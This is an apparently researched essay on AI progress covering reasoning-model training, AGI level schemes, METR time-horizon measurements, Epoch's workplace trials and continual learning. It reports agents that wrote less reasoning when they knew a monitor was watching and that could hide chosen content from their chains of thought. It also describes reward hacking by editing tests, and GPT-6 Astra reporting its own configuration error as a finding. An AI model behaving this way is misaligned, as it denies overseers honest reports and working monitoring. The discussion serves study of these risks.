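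Under this formula, the model learns nothing from a question if all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, because every score then equals the average. Developers therefore need a large supply of questions that the model answers correctly sometimes but not always, and whose answers a program can check. Mathematics and programming have many such questions. The choice of a research project is much harder to score, because the result may take months and may depend on luck. This is one reason to expect the later stages of the roadmap to need more than this training loop.

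DeepSeek applied the method to a model with no previous training in written reasoning, and called the result R1-Zero. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 16% to 71%. Its working grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek gave no reward for length. The working was also hard to read and mixed several languages, because the training selected for correct answers, which depended only partly on readable working. To produce R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples. It also added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced accuracy.

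OpenAI reported similar gains for o1. GPT-4o, its main model without this training, solved 12% of the AIME problems, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. A vote among 64 attempts raised that to 83%, and using a scoring model to pick the best of 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Going from one attempt to 64 doubles the computation six times, so the vote gained about one and a half percentage points per doubling. OpenAI also found that accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used, both in training and when the model answered questions.

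Reasoning models therefore gave developers a new way to use chips to increase capability. Developers could let an existing model reason for longer instead of waiting for a bigger one, and could train the next model on the best of the resulting text. But a chip being used for one hard problem isn't available for other work, so a company with a fixed number of chips has to choose between running many copies of a model that reason briefly and fewer copies that reason for longer.

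### A real stage, or more of the same?

Measurements that OpenAI published in November 2026 help separate the gains due to reasoning from other progress. They cover base models, which have been pre-trained but not trained further in reasoning. The measure is log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower number means better prediction.

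OpenAI tested 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026). This means the typical probability that the model gave to the right token rose from about 37% to 40%. Although this improvement was small, Pachocki credits GPT-4's base model with making efficient chain-of-thought reasoning possible, which led to o1 and its successors.

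Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, hardly changed for almost three years after GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. On this evidence, reasoning was a real stage, because answers got much better while the base models hardly improved at predicting text.

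The data have weaknesses. They come from one company's code, the sample was small, and GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which could affect the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, though the blog's author doubts it.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides separate evidence for the main conclusion. It measured the time horizons of models that had to answer without written reasoning. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. These horizons doubled about once a year, while earlier work had found a doubling time of 182 days for software agents that could reason in writing. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but the two trends separated after GPT-4, and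 Redwood Research attributes most of the later gains to written reasoning.

### DeepMind's two-way grid

While researchers turned reasoning into a trained skill, AI companies and forecasters began publishing ladders of progress. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one of the most careful in *Levels of AGI* (November 2023). They thought a single threshold for AGI had caused confusion because people used the term both for how well a system performs and for how many things it can do. They therefore used a grid that grades the two separately.

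"Levels of AGI" classifies AI systems by performance and by whether they are narrow or general. "Emerging" AI is about equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" AI reaches at least the median of adults who have the relevant skill, "expert" AI the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" AI the 99th. "Superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. The paper rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman narrow AI. It rated ChatGPT as emerging general AI and placed no general system of 2023 higher.

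The authors thought that "competent" general AI came closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and they defined superintelligence as general AI at the superhuman level. A system could therefore be AGI for a long time, and improve a great deal, before it became superintelligent. They did not assume that it would move through the levels at an even pace.

The percentiles make the levels sound more measurable than they are. To test whether a system is "expert" in general, someone has to decide which tasks count, find adults skilled in each, and decide how many tasks amount to "most". The paper discussed what a good test would need, including realistic tasks and regular additions, but did not include one. A single grade also hides how uneven most systems' abilities are. A model can be expert at programming but worse than an unskilled person at reading a clock.

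The scheme's definition of generality includes "metacognitive" abilities such as learning new skills. The paper suggests that being able to learn new skills might speed up progress to the next level. The scheme does not require a system's weights to change after its release, so a model that learned a new skill from instructions in its prompt might qualify without continual learning in the stricter sense.

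### Aschenbrenner's unhobbling

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that models had far more ability than people could get out of them. A model of the time had to answer a hard mathematics problem more or less immediately, without working through it first. It had no long-term memory and could barely use a computer. He called the removal of such obstacles "unhobbling".

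His forecast begins with effective compute. He counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and estimated that hardware and algorithms each added about half an order of magnitude a year. Together that gives tenfold annual growth, close to the estimate by Genewein and colleagues. He expected base models to gain three to six orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4. He then added unhobbling, which he expected to turn the chatbot into something like a remote co-worker, an agent that a company could take on, give access to its systems, and leave to work alone on a project for weeks.

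Most of his account of reasoning concerned time. He supposed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, the few hundred tokens that a chatbot could use productively amounted to a few minutes of thought, and a few million would amount to months. He expected that fairly little additional training could teach models to plan and correct themselves over these longer periods. OpenAI's release of o1 three months later supported his view of both the problem and how to solve it.

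Counting unhobbling in the same units as chips is less convincing. Aschenbrenner estimated that chain of thought was worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics and reasoning problems, but it may be worth much less for looking up a fact or writing a letter. Each obstacle can also be removed only once, so a forecast that relies on unhobbling depends on finding new ones, whereas a trend in chip production may continue for years.

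The automated AI researcher comes after the remote co-worker, and at this step the ladder becomes a takeoff forecast. Aschenbrenner imagined the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers working day and night, who might compress a decade of progress in algorithms, about five orders of magnitude, into a year or less. That requires research to speed up at least tenfold on average and to continue through about seventeen doublings of efficiency. Thorstad's objections apply directly, and a shortage of chips for experiments could slow the work even if ideas remained plentiful. Aschenbrenner discussed such bottlenecks but expected them to slow the process, not prevent it.

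He saw models' inability to learn on the job as a serious obstacle. A model starts every project like a clever employee who arrived five minutes ago and has read none of the company's documents or messages. But he thought very long prompts might solve much of this, since the model could read that material before it started. Continual learning could therefore be part of unhobbling rather than a separate stage.

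### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI's scale, the best-known ladder, became public in July 2024, when Bloomberg reported on a company staff meeting. The scale ran from chatbots at level 1 to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation at level 5. According to Axios, OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company's systems were at level 1 but "on the cusp" of level 2. The Decoder reported that they also demonstrated a model based on GPT-4 with some new, more human-like abilities. OpenAI released o1 two months later.

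Level 2 had the most specific definition. Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that a reasoner could do "basic problem-solving tasks" as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools. This leaves the choice of tasks open, and "basic" suggests easy tasks while "doctorate" suggests hard ones. The definition of Level 4 was looser. Axios described innovators as AI that can "aid in invention", while The Decoder described AI that can make new inventions. A calculator can aid invention, so whether a system has reached Level 4 depends largely on which wording is used. OpenAI had published no test for any of the levels.

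Goldman's main complaint was that the list left out AGI, OpenAI's stated goal. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and The Decoder matched this to level 5. Goldman thought it could equally be level 4, or a sixth level that OpenAI had not mentioned. The question mattered commercially because, under OpenAI's structure at the time, its board decided when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI.

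Critics also objected that the upper levels described superintelligence. Bostrom had distinguished several kinds, including one that thinks like a person but much faster and another that combines many smaller minds into something far more capable. An AI that did a whole organisation's work would resemble the second kind, and even a reasoner with PhD-level skill would work much faster than any person.

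The objection is strongest for level 5, but how strong depends on which organisation the AI could replace. AI that could run a corner shop would be useful and quite ordinary, while AI that could replace a large pharmaceutical company, including its research, would be superhuman in breadth and probably in speed. It might still fall short of the standard Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence, because it could match the company without surpassing it.

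The order of the levels is another weak point. Many people act competently for days without being able to solve doctoral-level problems, and taxi firms and factories run well without inventing anything. AI might likewise become a competent agent before it is a good reasoner, or run an organisation before it can innovate. The levels look more like different uses of AI than steps that each depend on the last. Training in reasoning helped models act over many steps, so putting reasoners before agents was easier to justify than the rest of the order.

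| Ladder | What it measures | Test for each level | Continual learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's levels | Performance compared with skilled adults, with narrow and general AI graded separately | Percentiles, but no agreed set of tasks | Learning new skills counts towards generality |
| Aschenbrenner's unhobbling | Effective compute, plus the obstacles that developers have removed | Compute can be counted, but the co-worker and researcher are only job descriptions | An obstacle that long prompts might largely overcome |
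| OpenAI's five levels | The kind of work AI can do | Short descriptions and no published tests | Absent |

Only Aschenbrenner's ladder included an estimate of speed, which he based on compute trends and assumptions about research, not on the order of the stages. DeepMind's grid is the most useful of the three for measuring takeoff, because the time between "competent" and "superhuman" general AI is close to what takeoff models estimate, but it can't be used this way until the missing test exists.

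### Reasoning without a written trace

All three ladders date from a time when difficult reasoning seemed to require text. By late 2026 models could do more of it internally. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people monitor AI are weakening.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. At the rate Redwood Research measured, roughly one doubling a year, a rise of that size would take nearly three years. Astra may have broken sharply from the trend, but part of the gain could also come from memorised problems or methods, a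 possibility Redwood Research raises about its own tests too.

Better base models explain some of the change. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that models with lower log-perplexity reason better without writing out their reasoning, and that some architecture changes also help. After its long plateau, the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models began to fall quickly in February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) puts the new rate of decline at 0.156 a year, about seven times the rate from 2022 to 2025.

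Chains of thought became useful because a transformer can do only a limited amount of calculation between one token and the next. Some architectures raise that limit. According to press reports cited in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), Astra is a "looped" transformer, which passes its data through the same layers several times before it produces a token. The model can therefore do more calculation between tokens and has less need to write down intermediate results.

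The text that models write has become a less dependable guide to their reasoning. When AISI asked models to leave particular things out of their chains of thought, recent models did this better than older ones, although they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase this control. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew that a monitor was watching. When Astra came out, safety researchers argued publicly about whether people could still follow its reasoning. Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 position paper calling for developers to measure and report this.

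Models may therefore have needed a written chain of thought only temporarily for problems that take a person minutes. But forty minutes is a small part of a research project, and on problems that take days, a model still needs somewhere to store the many results it has to keep track of. AISI likewise expects monitoring to remain useful for misbehaviour that requires a long chain of reasoning.

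## Agents and the length of task they can finish, 2025 to 2026

A reasoning model becomes an agent when scaffolding, the software around it, gives it a goal and a list of tools, such as a command line, a file editor and a web browser. The model reasons about the goal and then writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and an action. The scaffolding returns the result, and the model reasons again. This loop continues until the model marks the job finished or reaches a limit on time or tokens.

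Suppose a model has to fix a program that crashes on certain dates. It plans to find the one function that reads dates, but a search of the code turns up two. It tries a bad date on each, edits the one that crashes, and runs the program's tests. Three tests that used to pass now fail because another part of the program relied on the old behaviour, so the model undoes the edit and makes a narrower one. A model without tools could have written the first edit, but it could not have run the tests that exposed the problem.

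Early agents were bad at changing course in this way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) examined failed runs by two of OpenAI's models. In 12 of 31 failures, an agent built on a version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed. The reasoning model o1 did this in only 2 of 32. It most often failed by giving up too soon (16 times), although the tasks it failed were harder than those GPT-4 failed. The drop in repeated actions is some evidence that reaching one stage of the roadmap brought the next one sooner.

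### Training, memory and delegation

Developers train agents with the same kind of reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models, but they replace the list of questions with task environments. An environment consists of an instruction, a computer with the necessary files and tools, and a way to check the result. For the date problem, the check could be a set of tests that the agent can't see. Each attempt is a sequence of reasoning and tool calls.

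Training agents on long tasks is harder than training them on mathematics problems. Each attempt gets a single score for hundreds of actions, so the algorithm has little information about which actions mattered. Scores also take longer to collect. Sixteen attempts at a three-hour task use 48 hours of running time and produce 16 scores. The agent may also find a way to pass the check without doing the task, for instance by editing the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it affects evaluation as well as training.

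Long tasks can also fill a model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. If each round of the loop adds 2,000 tokens, a window of a million tokens is full after 500 rounds. The scaffolding can then have the model summarise its work and continue from the summary, but the summary may leave out something that matters later, such as a fix that has already failed. Agents can also keep notes in files, but these only help if the agent reads them when they are relevant.

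Delegation saves some of this space. A lead agent can hand part of the job to another copy of the model, which starts with an empty context window and sends back a short report in place of everything it read. Several copies can also work at once, which is most useful when the parts of the job are independent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and employs most of Kwa's group, counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. Delegating that kind of work to more agents doesn't remove the difficulty.

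### How errors compound

In 2025 METR observed that agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*). A simple calculation shows why. If an agent makes a fatal, uncorrected error with probability e at each step, its chance of completing n steps is

(1 − e)^n

and it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/e steps.

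| Uncorrected errors per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 13% | almost 0% | 34 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | almost 0% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% would barely change its score on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the agent can finish. If developers halve the error rate at regular intervals, that length grows exponentially. They can lower the error rate by making the model err less often or correct more of its errors. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but corrects nine in ten of those errors does as well as one that errs on 0.1% of steps and corrects none.

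If an agent's error rate is constant, its chance of finishing a task falls with the task's length much as a radioactive substance decays, an idea the philosopher Toby Ord explores in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. In practice, the error rate can change during a run. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier mistakes made later ones more likely in models that did not reason first, while the accuracy of the reasoning model Qwen3 stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn. A model that reconsiders its answers also sometimes replaces a right one with a wrong one.

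### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues turned these ideas into a measurement of models called the time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take a skilled person. To estimate a model's horizon, they needed a set of tasks, the time skilled people take to complete each one, and a curve relating the model's success rate to those times.

The original set had 170 tasks in three groups. The shortest were 66 single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and include fixing the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another (56 minutes). The last seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. A program can score every task.

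METR hired people with an average of about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and timed more than 800 attempts at the tasks, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human time. They then ran each model about eight times on every task and counted each run as a success or a failure. On tasks with a continuous score, a run succeeded if it reached a threshold that represented human performance.

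Finally, they fitted a curve for each model:

probability of success = σ(β·(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts any number into a probability, and σ(0) is one half, so the model has a 50% chance of success when t equals h. With natural logarithms and β = 1, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t). A model with a two-hour horizon would then complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

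In this example, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter in real models, so a model that sometimes finished hard tasks still couldn't reliably finish moderate ones. A constant error rate would make it about three times shorter. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026. *The Ineliminable Anchor* gives the horizons METR reported that month for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, a little less than three times apart.

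Despite this apparent support for the half-life idea, METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that success depends largely on the kind of task, and only partly on luck along the way. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task were a string of equally risky steps, as the half-life idea assumes, GPT-5 would have had mixed results on nearly all of them.

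METR chose a 50% success rate partly because higher rates are harder to measure. Estimating a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could make the result unreliable.

### From seven months to four

The first results covered models from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of 2 seconds, to OpenAI's o3 in 2025, with 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate. But o3 was well above the trend line, and the researchers thought growth might have sped up in 2024.

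Later data supported this. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt still called progress only somewhat faster than before, because he had thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by then. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measurement, which has 228 tasks and gives a doubling time of about 131 days for models released since 2023.

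The longest horizons rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to about 90 minutes a year later, which is 4.5 doublings, or one every 2.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, after three more doublings at a rate of one about every 3.7 months. METR put the company's Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May.

The early growth in time horizons may overstate how quickly models improved. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Nearly three of the 4.5 doublings after March 2024 fall in this easy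 range. But the rise from 90 minutes to 12 hours was outside that range, and it was still faster than one doubling every four months.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), another re-analysis, tested the times recorded for humans. Some tasks had only a few successful human attempts, but METR's calculation treats their average time as exact. Allowing for this uncertainty in several ways never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, since an error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or five months of progress at the faster pace. METR may also have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possible bias that remains untested. If so, it would have underestimated how long those tasks are, and the true doubling time could be different.

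### The ceiling

By early 2026, few of METR's tasks were still too hard for the best models. Version 1.1 of the task set had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though METR had human times for only five of those. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even this larger set as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the central figure of 12 hours literally, but it still made her January forecast of about 24 hours by the end of the year look too cautious. When METR added Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

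*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's results on a new set of tasks, some of them longer and more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to Astra's level in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one about every four months. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but there is no sign of a slowdown.

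People often extend the trend to a horizon of one working month, which METR counts as 167 hours. From 12 hours, that is

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8 doublings

which would take about 15 months at four months each and 27 months at seven. The two answers are May 2027 and May 2028, counting from February 2026. Kwa and colleagues had originally projected a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. But the starting point is also uncertain, and it matters at least as much as the pace.

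| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | 20 months | 35 months |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 15 months | 27 months |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |

These dates are for a 50% chance of success. If the tasks agents can finish 80% of the time are four times shorter, reaching month-long tasks at 80% takes two more doublings, or another eight months at the faster pace.

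### What a month-long horizon would mean

A time horizon measures how long a person would need for a task, not how long an agent can run unattended. The 30 hours that Anthropic's model spent formalising Fermat's Last Theorem was the model's own working time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks that agents complete.

METR's contractors were also new to the code they worked on, as were the models. On a small set of real jobs from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' success rates were in line with what the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio held for longer work, a task that took a contractor one month (167 working hours) would take an experienced colleague between 9 and 33 hours. A company whose agents had a one-month horizon could therefore find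 that they succeeded only half the time on tasks that would take its own engineers one to four days.

The tasks also come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. This variation matters because forecasters rely heavily on the measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that AI Futures has called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, and that many people who share the graph imply that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

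### Work that is easy to check

METR's tasks are also alike in that a program can check whether the agent has succeeded. In training, this lets developers run and score as many attempts as they can afford. While working on a task, the agent can test each change and repair what it has broken. An agent that makes errors on 1% of its steps and catches 99% of those errors would have an even chance of finishing a task of nearly 7,000 steps, if uncaught errors were the only reason it could fail.

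MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR developed with the research group Epoch AI, tests agents on long tasks by having them rebuild real programs from scratch. Some of these programs contain tens of thousands of lines of code, and agents may work alone for weeks. A person would need far more than a working week to rebuild a program of that size. The best model scored 56% by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But the original program shows almost everything the new one should do, and few long jobs define the correct result so completely.

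METR's November results also include work of the opposite kind. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good experiments is closer to an AI researcher's central work than fixing bugs is, so the models' weakness at it is a serious problem for anyone who expects long time horizons to lead directly to self-improvement.

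Whether the gap will close by itself depends on how quickly the two kinds of ability improve. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a task was novel or took place in a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. If this holds in general, models are worse at harder-to-check work but are improving at it about as quickly. However, the three measures on which Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. Even Kwa's messier tasks were scored automatically, so the results may not apply to work where success is a matter of judgement.

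Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is large and growing. He compared estimates of METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about tasks inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If the companies compared AI with staff who knew the work well, that familiarity alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18. The estimates were also converted from scores on a general index of capability, which adds error.

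A constant 33-fold gap would delay useful agents by about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace, but wouldn't change the speed of progress after that. If the gap is growing, progress is also slower than the graph shows. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did, which suggests a growing gap, but four months is a short time to establish a trend.

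### Epoch's trial on its own work

Epoch AI tested agents on its own employees' work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results against the standards they apply to people. Each task had a list of requirements, and a model's score was the proportion its work met. A score of 100% meant Epoch would be content to hand the task over to the model.

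Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues caution that this doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

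A person who made this mistake might take an hour to find it and a minute to fix it. But an automatic check that the experiment had finished and produced a write-up would have missed it, and a reader who trusted the write-up would have come away with a false belief about AI. METR has found something similar in software, where agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do.

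The newest models did no better by Epoch's standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in the November round met it on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of general capability. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important results. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a problem for any plan that has agents check one another. However, two of the Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

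The trial is small, and one organisation set both the tasks and the standard. A pass mark of 100% also counts useful but unfinished work as a failure. An employee might accept a draft that meets four-fifths of the requirements and correct the rest, if finding the faults takes less time than starting again. So the result is consistent with agents that save their users a good deal of time, but not yet with agents that can replace them.

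It is also consistent with long time horizons. An agent can rebuild a program over several weeks because it can see from the program where it has gone wrong, yet the same agent can spoil a chart in minutes. Fable 5.1 did this when Epoch asked for a graphic in its house style, crowding in far too much information despite having plenty of examples to imitate. Epoch removed basic charts from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one at the first attempt, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. Counting how many tasks pass this point would come closer than a time horizon does to Davidson's measure of takeoff, the share of cognitive work that AI could readily take over.

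## Continual learning, the disputed stage, 2025 to 2026

After Fable 5.1 made Epoch's chart too crowded, an editor could have told it what to leave out, but the advice would have lasted only for that session unless somebody saved it. A newly hired designer would have learned what to leave out after hearing the complaint once or twice.

In her first week, a new analyst at an insurance company learns things that a colleague could write down, such as where the claims data are and who approves payments. By the second month, she knows that one regional office enters dates in the wrong order, because she lost an afternoon to the error. By the sixth month, she can glance at a table of claims and sense that something is wrong before she can say what.

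A model with fixed weights can find the claims data if someone has saved a note. It can also account for the wrong dates if it retrieves the note at the right moment. The ability to spot a suspicious table is harder to supply, because it came from practice on hundreds of tables and nobody could put it into a sentence.

### Stability and plasticity

To learn from practice like this, a model would probably have to change its weights, but training it on each day's work risks catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to single-digit numbers and then to add two. The network forgot how to add one as it learned to add two. Nothing in the later training rewarded it for keeping its earlier answers right.

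The problem is easiest to see in a network with a single weight, w. Suppose the old job goes best when w is 2 and the new one when w is 6, and the error on each job is the square of the distance from its best value. Training on the new job alone moves w to 6. The developer can add a penalty of strength s for moving away from 2, so that the training algorithm minimises

(w − 6)² + s·(w − 2)²

and w settles at (6 + 2s)/(1 + s).

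| Penalty s | Final value of w | Error on the old job | Error on the new job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

Researchers call the ability to keep old skills "stability" and the ability to acquire new ones "plasticity". With one weight, more of either means less of the other. A real network has billions of weights, and many of them matter little to any particular skill, so a good method could store the new skill where it does the least harm. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind penalized changes to each weight according to how much they would hurt earlier tasks. Developers can also mix old training examples in with the new ones. This works well, but they have to keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

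### Learning without changing the weights

Most products avoid the problem by storing what an agent learns as text. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark by a team with members at University College London, defines continual learning broadly enough to include this:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for everything the agent keeps outside them, and e for new experience. U is the procedure that uses experience to update θ and s. In an agent with frozen weights, θ′ equals θ and all learning goes into s.

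The simplest form of continual learning is a very long context window that holds everything the agent has read and done. If a day's work produces 30,000 tokens of text, a window of 15 million tokens would hold 500 working days, which is long enough for most people to get good at a job. But a standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a window 15 times as long needs about 225 times as many comparisons. Developers have variants that need less computation, but a model that can find one fact among millions of tokens may still fail to combine fifty related ones.

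A retrieval system instead keeps notes in a database and shows the model only a few of them. It converts each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same for the task, and picks the closest matches. This takes little computation, but it fails when the useful note doesn't resemble the task. A request for last quarter's losses may not call up a note about how one office writes its dates.

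Skill libraries store procedures. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, saved each working program under a short description and called it from later programs. Unlike a summary, a saved program keeps all its details, but many skills are hard to write as a program, including the analyst's ability to spot a suspicious table.

Agents also have to decide what to write down, and they often choose badly. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared memories that a model wrote from all its experience at once with memories that it revised batch by batch, as a working agent would have to. The tasks included online shopping and simulated household chores. The revised memories were worse, even though they came from the same kind of experience. One likely reason is that each revision works from an earlier summary, so later revisions cannot recover a detail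 that was dropped.

### Changing the weights after release

A developer can limit the damage from new training by changing fewer weights. A layer might contain a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of weights, or about 16.8 million. Low-rank adaptation freezes that matrix, trains two smaller ones, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. The two smaller matrices have 65,536 weights in total, or 0.4% as many. A company could train a separate pair, called an adapter, for each customer and load it when that customer logs in.

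Small updates can still cause a lot of forgetting. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then retested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training, by 71% with low-rank adaptation, and by only 11% with their method, which gives the model a large bank of memory slots and updates only those that the new facts activate unusually strongly. The model learned the new facts equally well with all three methods. This is good evidence that much of the forgetting is avoidable, although isolated facts are probably easier to add than habits of judgement.

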